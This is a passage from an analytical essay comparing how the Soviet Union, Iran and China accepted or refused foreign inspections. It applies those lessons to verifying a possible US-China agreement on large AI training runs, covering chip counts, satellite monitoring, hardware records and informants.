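Some evidence suggests that inspection habits carried over from one treaty to the next. According to the Congressional Research Service, both negotiating teams for New START included former START I inspectors, who used their experience to revise the rules. START I had copied most of the inspectors' legal privileges from the INF Treaty. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the two governments accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range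 ones. By 2011, Russian officers had been escorting Americans around missile bases for most of the previous 23 years. They knew which secrets the procedures protected, and they had their own inspection teams visiting the United States.

But habit had little influence when it conflicted with policy. Russia ended the inspections with one announcement, and there is no sign that its officers or diplomats publicly resisted. The pandemic may have made this easier. Visits had already been suspended for more than two years, so Putin's government could refuse to resume them without having to expel a working inspection team.

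The record also fits poorly with the idea that access depends on the leader, since inspections continued under Gorbachev, Yeltsin, Putin and Medvedev. Putin then stopped them after accepting them for some twenty years. His view of the bargain had changed, though his decision alone was enough to end them.

Habit probably made inspections easier and less alarming, which would have helped them last through the bad relations after 2014. But Russian interest in limiting American forces could explain the same nine years on its own, and we can't tell from the Russian record which explanation is right. Only closed states that never had a period like glasnost can show whether a government can accept deep verification without one.

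## Inspections that Iran and China have accepted without political opening

Iran has never had a period like glasnost. Clerics decide who may stand for election, and the courts jail journalists. Yet from January 2016 the Iranian government let foreign inspectors visit its uranium plants as often as every day and leave cameras and seals in place. China has also admitted foreign inspectors hundreds of times, though seldom near its armed forces.

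### What Iran agreed to in 2015

The inspectors in Iran came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, lets the IAEA check the nuclear material Iran declares. Many countries also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and lets it visit more places, including undeclared ones. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006.

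Iran's main secret was how far it had got with enriching uranium. Enrichment uses fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. This agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), limited Iran to 3.67 per cent enrichment and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years.

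An annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out the detailed rules for inspecting Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plant at Natanz daily for 15 years. Instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals transmitted their status. The IAEA could monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. These inspections went further than those under the INF Treaty, which kept American monitors outside the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory.

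Inspectors watched the whole supply chain, which made a secret plant harder to build because Iran would also have needed secret ore and centrifuges. As an illustration with invented numbers, if inspectors had independent 50% chances of noticing the missing ore, the missing centrifuge rotors and the hidden plant itself, Iran would escape detection only one time in eight (0.5³).

The IAEA could also ask to visit undeclared sites. It had to give its reasons in writing, and Iran could suggest another way of settling the matter. If they did not agree within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European countries and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The process could take 24 days, much longer than the nine hours a Soviet host had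 to get INF inspectors to the base they had named. Iran could have moved a few machines in that time, though uranium particles are hard to clean up completely.

The agreement also protected Iranian secrets. It barred requests for access aimed at interfering with military activities and required the IAEA to guard commercial and technical information. Iran would generally accept inspectors only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans, as Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out. Iran therefore showed its plants to an international agency rather than to its main adversary. That reduces the military risk of openness but does not remove it, as Iraq's experience with inspectors in the 1990s showed.

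In return, the Security Council ended its nuclear sanctions. The European Union reopened its banks and its oil market to Iran, and the United States stopped penalising foreign companies that bought Iranian oil. It also agreed to allow sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets. None of this took effect until the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the first agreed limits on its nuclear programme.

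Sanctions relief explains Iran's consent to deep verification much better than liberalisation does. Hassan Rouhani's election as president in 2013, after he promised to end Iran's isolation, might suggest a political opening. But American and Iranian officials had begun meeting secretly in Oman before he was elected, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had final authority before and after. In November 2019 Iranian security forces killed hundreds of protesters, yet the IAEA made 33 visits under the Additional Protocol that year, according to the European Leadership Network.

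### What the inspectors reported

In November 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, called the inspection system in Iran the most robust in the world. *IAEA knows more about Iran thanks to JCPOA* (World Nuclear News, 2017) reports him saying that his inspectors were spending about 3,000 days a year in the field there, twice as many as in 2013, and that they had placed around 2,000 seals and visited every location they needed to.

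Critics of the agreement doubted that the figures meant much. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute that opposed the deal, counted only the working days that inspectors spent on inspections. Its total rose from 689 in 2013 to 2,170 in 2015, then fell to 1,042 in 2016, the first year of the agreement. Part of the fall may have occurred because Iran had just put so much equipment into storage. FDD made a stronger point by comparing Iran with Canada, where inspectors spent 751 days in 2016. That was fewer than in Iran, but the IAEA had concluded that Canada had no undeclared nuclear activities and had not reached that conclusion about Iran.

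Military sites were the most contested. At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA suspected past work on explosives for a bomb, Iranian technicians took the samples in September 2015 while the agency monitored them. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and the IAEA later asked to see places identified in the documents. Iran refused access to two of them for months in 2020. The International Crisis Group reported that after an agreement that August, inspectors took samples at one and arranged to visit the other. As with the Soviet biological programme, the inspectors relied on information from others to know where to look.

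### How access shrank after 2018

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement and began restoring sanctions. Iran kept to its side for another year. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) dates Iran's first step away from the agreement to 8 May 2019.

| Period | What the IAEA could do | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2019 | Everything in the 2015 agreement | Sanctions lifted |
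| May 2019 to February 2021 | Continue monitoring while Iran exceeded the limits one by one | American sanctions back in force |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Visit declared plants and leave cameras running, without seeing the new recordings | A new Iranian law against the extra inspections |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Visit declared plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement | A censure by the IAEA's governing board |
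| Since June 2025 | Visit none of the bombed plants, and in most periods only the Bushehr power station | Israeli and American attacks |

Iran used the inspections to put pressure on the other parties. In February 2021 it stored the camera recordings instead of destroying them, so that the IAEA could fill the gap if the agreement were revived. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran disconnected 27 cameras, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it does not expect to be able to reconstruct the record.

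But Iran let the inspectors stay. They were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025, when it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA could therefore estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material. The agency had less success with older questions about undeclared locations. On 12 June its board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several of them. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June.

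The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, the day the IAEA's board demanded more information. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency inspected only Bushehr from then until early June. Inspectors could not enter any nuclear facility during the next reporting period, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

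Little has changed since. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA asked Iran to consider "incremental steps", as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, as the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

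Gharibabadi also said that the IAEA's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but this is an unusually clear case of the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors need to go into the tunnels to find the uranium, but they would also see whether the bombs reached it, and an American planner could use that information to decide whether to bomb again.

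The argument is weaker for undamaged sites. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that escaped the attacks of June 2025, and only three are at Bushehr. Iran may fear that inspecting the other ten would help someone choose new targets, it may be withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations, or it may be hiding material, and we can't tell which from its refusal.

Iran's record counts against the claim that deep verification needs political opening. The state stayed closed from the time it let inspectors in until it shut them out. Their access depended on the bargain, and it shrank after the United States withdrew the benefits and nearly ended after the attacks. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to protect, and sanctions had cut deeply into its oil income. It would be hard to put China under comparable pressure.

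### Chemical plants, reactors and listening stations in China

China was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical factories to check that production matches what the government has declared. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) counts 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, more than in any other country. China's Foreign Ministry had counted 260 by June 2011, so inspections averaged about 33 a year between those dates.

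Of the 701 inspections, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. Many of the others concerned shells and canisters that the Japanese army left behind in 1945. China says these have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. The convention obliges Japan to pay for destroying them and to supply the equipment and experts. At Haerbaling, in the north-east, OPCW inspectors verify the destruction in person and with recording equipment (OPCW, 2024).

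China had good reasons to join the convention. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which would have hurt China's growing chemical industry, and membership gave China a legal claim against Japan. The inspections also exposed relatively few secrets, since inspectors learn little about the Chinese army by visiting a pesticide factory.

OPCW inspections in China have not gone smoothly every year. In 2022 the OPCW's director general said that his inspectors would not complete their programme of industrial inspections because of Chinese travel restrictions. China's delegation, in its *Chinese Statement during the General Debate of EC-100* (2022), rejected the blame and told the OPCW to respect China's COVID-19 rules. A Chinese paper published by OPCW (2023) reports 75 industrial inspections since 2018, a slower pace than before. The slowdown was caused by a quarantine policy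 that kept out nearly all foreigners, so it does not look like a retreat from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The convention also allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but none ever has. The OPCW's hundreds of visits therefore show that China admits inspectors to sites it has declared, but not whether it would admit them to an undeclared one.

China's nuclear safeguards are narrower. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections. Under an agreement in force since 1989, China offers a list of civilian facilities and the agency chooses a few to inspect, which have included an enrichment plant built with Russian centrifuges. China gained easier access to foreign nuclear technology and some standing as a responsible supplier. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring an Additional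 Protocol into force, but its version mainly requires reports on its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, which help the IAEA look for secret programmes there. Neither agreement covers China's weapons plants or the material in its warheads.

China also hosts stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 ban on all nuclear tests that has not yet taken effect. According to the State Council Information Office, the treaty's organisation has certified five seismic and radionuclide stations since December 2016, in cities including Lanzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing. A sixth, at Kunming, detects very low-frequency sound and was certified in August 2025. Chinese staff run the stations, and in exchange for hosting them China takes part in a global monitoring network.

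In Kazakhstan in 1986, the Soviet government let Americans choose sites about 200 kilometres from its main test range. The Chinese cities named above are all much farther from Lop Nur, China's test range in the western desert. The test-ban treaty would allow on-site inspections once in force, but China and the United States have signed it without ratifying it.

### Checks on exports and on auditors

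American officials also inspect Chinese companies under export controls rather than arms treaties. When an American firm exports equipment with possible military uses, the Commerce Department may want to check that it is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as the licence allows. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges these end-use checks and sends officials along.

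The checks had largely stopped during the pandemic. In October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the department could put the company concerned on its "unverified" list, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days it could move the company to a much stricter blacklist. China's Ministry of Commerce began arranging visits again, and that December the department removed more than two dozen Chinese firms from the unverified list.

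An end-use check covers only one item at one address, and the ministry decides when it happens. A company could lend a machine to an army laboratory after the inspectors had left. Still, Chinese officials changed their practice within weeks of a specific threat to specific companies.

The dispute over auditors lasted much longer. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China refused to let the board inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, saying that their working papers might contain state secrets and that a foreign regulator had no authority there. Chinese companies continued to sell shares in New York for years despite the refusal.

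In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove a company from American exchanges if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 Chinese companies faced delisting. On 26 August 2022 American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 of the board's employees spent that autumn in Hong Kong examining work by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board announced that it had had full access for the first time. The following spring, the board reported serious faults in most of the audits it had examined.

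China protected its secrets by controlling what was in the papers. Inspectors could look at some sensitive details, such as personal data, but not take them away. Chinese regulators sat in on interviews. They also rewrote their confidentiality rules so that companies would keep state secrets out of the files they gave their auditors. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of listing as a reason, but their departure also meant that the board could not inspect the accounts of some of China's most strategic businesses.

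Xi Jinping's government was tightening its control over data, companies and the press in 2022, so domestic politics cannot explain the agreement. The government gave way because the American law set a deadline after which refusal would bring a large financial loss, and because the two sides found a way to open the files once they no longer held most of the secrets.

### What China has refused

China publishes no figures for its nuclear warheads or missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019) found that China's defence white paper of that year gave no detail on its nuclear forces except that one new missile, the DF-26, had entered service. China used to send the IAEA yearly figures for its civilian plutonium, but the last set is for the end of 2016.

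China's 2025 white paper on arms control was its first in 20 years. It was also the first official statement of Chinese nuclear policy since the rapid growth of the country's arsenal became public, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. The white paper states China's reasons for having nuclear weapons and its promise never to use them first. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, describes China as embracing transparency selectively and on its own terms.

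China has been just as guarded about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) sent an international team to Wuhan, where doctors had identified the first cases. The team spent two of its four weeks in quarantine and a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Chinese officials showed the team summaries but refused to hand over the raw records of the first 174 patients, citing privacy. In July the WHO proposed a second stage that included laboratory audits, and a Chinese deputy health minister rejected it. Four years later the WHO's advisers were still asking for early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and information about work in the city's laboratories.

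The refusal does not show that a laboratory caused the pandemic, since a government that did not know the cause might also have kept investigators away because either answer could have embarrassed it. No treaty obliged China to open the laboratories, and nobody, including the WHO, offered it much in return. China had a clear gain to expect from the audits, and sensitive material could be removed from the papers in advance. The investigators in Wuhan wanted records that nobody had prepared for foreigners to see, and the best China could hope for was to be cleared of blame.

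### Does transparency favour the stronger side?

Chinese officials defend their nuclear secrecy without rejecting transparency outright. The State Council Information Office says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security environment, and that openness about intentions and policies has "the most practical significance" in present conditions. It also says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep, verifiable cuts first, and that others should join the talks "when conditions are ripe". In 1946, when the Soviet Union was the weaker side, it also wanted disarmament to come before international control.

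Behind this position is an argument about survival. A small nuclear force deters an attack only if some of it would survive one, and secrecy is a cheap way to make sure of that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker country has 50 missiles scattered among 500 possible hiding places, and that the stronger has 200 warheads to spare, each able to destroy one place. Attacking blind, it can expect to hit 20 of the missiles:

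50 × 200 / 500 = 20

The other 30 missiles are enough to make the attack a disaster for the attacker. If the two countries exchange maps, the stronger can destroy all 50 missiles and have 150 warheads left. If the stronger country has 400 missiles, the weaker one, with a single warhead on each of its own, could destroy at most 50 of them, even with a perfect map. Under equal disclosure, the weaker country could therefore lose its whole force, while the stronger could lose only an eighth. Missile defences make this worse for the weaker side, since they might stop the few missiles that survive. The Chinese paper criticises American plans for a global missile shield at length.

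The argument is sound but limited, and it resembles the one the Soviet government used against Open Skies in 1955. Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubts in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025) that more detailed Chinese transparency would necessarily have been good.

But this argument covers only the locations of missiles, and China also withholds totals. If the weaker country in the example announced that it had 50 missiles, the attacker would still not know which of the 500 places to hit. Concealing the total helps only if the adversary overestimates it, and even then it has a drawback. American officials cited China's growing arsenal as a reason for letting New START expire. They also publish their own estimate of the arsenal, recently about 600 warheads, so an official Chinese figure would reveal less than it once would have.

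Weakness is only part of the reason states refuse inspection. Strength makes openness less dangerous, but strong states still have other secrets to protect. The Soviet Union reached nuclear parity around 1970 and still refused inspectors until 1986. China's arsenal has grown quickly without a matching growth in what it discloses, but it is still far smaller than the American or Russian one, so it is too early to tell whether strength will make China more open. The American government was strong in 1987 and still decided that it did not want Soviet inspectors near its secret facilities.

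China is more open when it has little to lose. It told several countries in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and it has a launch notification agreement with Russia. It also calls for a binding verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The call may be sincere, but the United States has opposed such a system since 2001, so China has not had to respond to inspectors' requests under one.

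### How close inspectors have come to the Chinese military

Some foreign inspectors have reached Chinese military sites. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, China declared former chemical weapons factories, which OPCW inspectors could then check. It also declares a small laboratory at the army's Chemical Defence Institute that handles banned agents for protective research and is subject to inspection under the convention. A laboratory of the army's Academy of Military Medical Sciences also analyses samples for the OPCW, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*.

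The clearest exception is a pair of agreements on conventional forces that China signed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in 1996 and 1997. The parties exchange figures on their soldiers and equipment within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and inspect one another's units there. China and the Soviet Union had fought along their border in 1969, and China gained a quiet frontier when it wanted to concentrate on its economy and its eastern coast. The inspections give real military access, comparable to that agreed at Stockholm in 1986. They do not cover China's strategic nuclear forces, and the parties do not publish the figures they exchange.

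No foreign inspector has counted warheads at a Chinese missile base or stood at the gate of a Chinese missile factory. China has never accepted what the Soviet Union accepted in 1987, and Iran is not a comparable case, because the plants it opened made nuclear material rather than finished weapons. So it is still possible that a closed state with nuclear weapons must open politically before it admits inspectors to its most important weapons for the first time.

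The Chinese record is at least as consistent with another explanation, that China accepts inspections when it has something substantial to gain or lose and the inspectors can do their work without learning much else. Both conditions held when it joined the chemical convention, eight years after its army crushed the Tiananmen protests, and when it opened its auditors' files while Xi was tightening control. China has never had a comparable offer for its nuclear forces. The United States has asked it to join arms talks but has not proposed a treaty that would remove American weapons China fears in exchange for inspectors at Chinese bases, as the INF Treaty did for Gorbachev.

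## What the Soviet record implies for an AI agreement with China

Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would visit data centres, the large halls of computers where companies build and run AI models. Like the missile factory at Votkinsk, a data centre contains expensive equipment that is easy to count. It also resembles a Soviet biological institute, because the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day. How open China would have to be depends on what the agreement requires.

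### A duty to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), by the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, describes a demanding but limited agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation. A run above that amount would be illegal unless its owner had declared it and accepted monitoring. The agreement would not include a ceiling, so both countries could keep building more powerful models, and each would have some warning of what the other was doing.

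An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) adjust those numbers for weeks or months until the model performs well. Developers then use similar chips to run the finished model for customers, a process called inference. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that the most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs. The amount of computation used in training is therefore a rough measure of what a model will be able to do.

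Under Daley's plan, national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large computer clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without detection. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access.

Other proposals go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban the largest runs and require inspectors' approval for many smaller ones. The proposed thresholds for a ban that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

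Simple arithmetic shows how large a run has to be before it matters, and how fast inspectors would have to move. If N chips can each do p operations a second and achieve a fraction u of that, they complete C operations in

t = C / (N × p × u)

seconds. Take a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and chips that can do 10¹⁵ a second but achieve 40 per cent of it. A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 needs about 290 days.

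Daley wants cheating detected before the model is finished, because its owner can copy a finished model. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could take 24 days to open an undeclared site, which would use up most of the month available for detection. INF inspectors reached a base within nine hours of naming it, which would leave time to act.

Unlike missile limits, the threshold would also become outdated. If better methods each year halved the computation needed to train a given model, after three years a company could train it with an eighth of the computation and not have to declare it. Daley adds that some models improve when they use more computation on each answer, without any new training run. He defends the threshold as a useful warning sign for the near future, not as a lasting measure of capability.

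### Satellites and chip sales

The available ways of checking such an agreement ask very different things of China.

| Way of checking | Consent needed from the Chinese government | Openness needed in Chinese society | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and foreign chip sales records | None | None | In use, with large gaps |
| Inspectors counting chips at declared data centres | For every visit | Very little | Ready to use, but no AI treaty provides for it |
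| Records by which chips attest to their use | Constant | Very little | Research |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | For interviews | A great deal | Possible in the United States, dangerous in China |

A big data centre is hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling take 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines and cooling plant this requires. But while the Krasnoyarsk radar broke a treaty by its location alone, a data centre can lawfully be built anywhere, and photographs don't show what its chips are calculating. A government could also spread the chips over ten buildings of 15 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary commercial data centres.

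A bilateral agreement could at least protect this kind of monitoring, as the ABM Treaty did. AMC Insights (2026) examined a collection of past treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in bilateral agreements. It predicts that states will likewise use their own resources to monitor electricity use and chip movements.

Sales records can help account for chips that satellites miss. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and many data centres aren't used to train models. START I's bookkeeping for mobile missiles was similar. If foreign suppliers have sold China a million advanced chips and China declares 900,000, it has to explain the other 100,000.

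American sales records already give an incomplete count of the chips in China. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The records also omit every chip made in a Chinese factory. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build a domestic supply, though he thought they were many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitors at the factory gates could count Chinese-made chips, as Americans once counted missiles at Votkinsk, but China would have to let them in.

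### Counting chips at a declared data centre

Inspectors could start counting chips with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes physical inspection as established but invasive. Remote video inspection is somewhat less established, and is invasive mainly while technicians set it up.

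Consider a site that declares 100,000 chips and lists their serial numbers. Inspectors do not need to look at them all. They pick 300 numbers at random after the host has handed over the list, and ask to see those chips before anyone can move equipment in or out. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing or swapped for weaker ones, each pick has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a good chip. The chance that at least one of the 300 is bad is

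1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. The result would be almost the same at a site with a million chips, because it depends on the share that is bad and the number of picks. A smaller theft is harder to catch. If only 0.1 per cent were missing, the same check would find a gap 26 per cent of the time. The example also assumes that inspectors can recognise a bad chip when they see one. They can see an empty slot, but they might have to test a chip to discover that someone had put a weaker one in a genuine casing.

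Small thefts matter less than they seem to. One per cent of this site's chips is 1,000, and they would take about eight years to reach the threshold in the earlier example. To reach it much sooner, a government would have to take 1,000 chips from each of 100 such sites. Inspectors who visited just three of those sites would have about one chance in 8,500 of finding nothing wrong.

These inspections would not reveal an undeclared site. If the same government had another 100,000 chips in a building that was not on its list, inspectors could account for every chip at every declared site and still not find that building. INF inspectors had the same limitation. Only outside evidence, such as the sales ledger, a satellite image or an informant, could lead inspectors to the undeclared building.

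Counting the chips at a declared site also doesn't establish what they are being used for, which is what the agreement regulates. START I could treat every missile as fully loaded because this gave a useful upper limit on warheads. Assuming that every AI chip is training a model would be useless, because any large company serving customers would appear able to cross the threshold within weeks. MIRI notes that most chips used for inference can also train models, so someone has to check any claim that they are only doing inference.

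### Records that chips keep of their own use

Engineers hope to fill this gap with automatic records. In one design, a device beside the cluster computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from all the data going in and out, and the company keeps the data. If an inspector later asks about a particular hour, the company has to produce data that yield the same fingerprint, which substituted data would not. Other designs put the recorder inside the chip.

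Each government has reason to distrust a recorder that the other designed. American companies design many of the best AI chips, so Chinese officials might suspect a hidden function in them, and Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust.

These methods are still being developed. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of Nvidia H100 servers, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a blog post from within the field. A government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a sensible way to test the equipment, but the methods are still far from a system that China's security services could not defeat and would agree to install. *Hardware-Level Governance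 of AI Compute* quotes the judgment that the strictest level of AI auditing, which combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

If the recorders worked, they would need the Chinese government's cooperation every day but hardly any domestic openness, because their accuracy would not depend on a free press. Daley warns that even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, particularly if an intelligence agency combined them with satellite images and hiring data. Better AI would make such deductions easier, including from records that inspectors had stored years earlier.

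### People who know about the undeclared site

Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected, told the British about laboratories that no satellite had identified. An AI agreement would depend on informants like him whenever chip sales records failed to reveal a cluster, for example a hidden one that China ran on its own chips. Inspectors can also interview staff at declared sites, but an engineer with an official in the room has little reason to volunteer anything.

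The United States and China differ most in how freely employees could expose a violation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress in Washington. A large secret training run in the United States would have to stay hidden from people like them, who could tell reporters about it. An employee in China who exposed such a run to foreigners could expect to go to prison.

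Three American government agencies warned in an advisory that new Chinese regulations could endanger even companies that verify their own supply chains, and that some staff might be unable to enter or leave China (Sky News Arabia, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the rules were not aimed at any one country and accused the United States of double standards.

The hunt for undeclared sites is therefore the part of Daley's agreement that most needs Chinese openness. Counting chips and reading meters require a government's consent, and the Soviet Union consented to inspections while it still had censors. The ledger can partly make up for the lack of informants as long as foreign companies supply most of China's advanced chips, but it will become less useful as Chinese factories catch up.

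### Would China cheat while American law bound American companies?

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, which also criticised New START, published the bluntest case against any agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They say China knows that American courts will make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party will let Chinese companies break it. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access for as long as the American advantage lasts.

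The difference in law is real. The Soviet biological programme is the best precedent for their argument, although they rely on Versailles and nuclear treaties instead. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. START I had them, and the State Department found that Russia kept to the treaty's central limits for 15 years, even though no Russian court could have forced it to. Foreign inspectors can do part of the work that courts do in an open country, provided the inspectors know where to look.

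Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI cannot be verified at all, because one model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design proteins in the evening with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument. It would be a good argument against a treaty on how people use finished models, but Daley's duty applies earlier, while thousands of chips are drawing power to make a model.

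They then call for strict controls on those same chips. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, the same tracking can help check a treaty, and if smugglers defeat it, both the treaty and the export controls are weakened. Checking a treaty is harder, though, because the treaty can fail over one hidden cluster, while export controls succeed if they slow China down, even when some chips get through.

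Their second reason, that China is behind, raises a harder problem, which Daley largely concedes. His agreement suits two countries that expect a close race and fear surprises. If a lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader gains nothing by announcing its plans and only helps its rival. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). That belief may make China unwilling to accept limits, and the American lead may make the United States unwilling to give warnings, which better inspection would not change.

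### Designing checks for governments that distrust each other

Other researchers accept that both governments might cheat, and design checks to withstand it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), an Oxford report, assumes that states may spend heavily and take large risks to defeat the checks. It looks for methods that would still work, and leaves open where any limit should be set.

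The Soviet record supports their starting point, since American and Soviet officials did not trust each other in 1988 either. But it also suggests that a sound design is not enough. At Votkinsk the two sides agreed on X-ray imaging and then quarrelled over how to use the machine. Two governments that agree on a recorder for AI clusters could likewise quarrel over its settings.

Daley proposes that the inspected country should be able to check for itself what a monitoring device collects, keeps and passes on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that a whole system could resist a hostile state. He also sees a vicious circle in which a country afraid of spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves room for doubt. Opponents in the inspecting country then cite that doubt to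 demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Baker was more hopeful in his 2023 report on nuclear verification. He concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. To prepare, engineers would have to find secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a first, incomplete system that they could extend quickly when they wanted to.

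Three years later, the engineers have test sites but no finished product, and governments have not set up even the partial system. Baker also wrote before developers had learned to gain so much from computation after training. His advice to start with a partial system still fits the Soviet record, in which inspectors watched military exercises near Minsk before they entered missile bases.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that checks on exported chips could also test methods for a later treaty. American officials already make end-use checks in China, and the United States allows sales of some advanced chips under licence. A licence could require the buyer to accept video inspection of the chips. Both governments would then learn what such inspections reveal before a treaty depended on them.

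### Rules that China's political system could carry out

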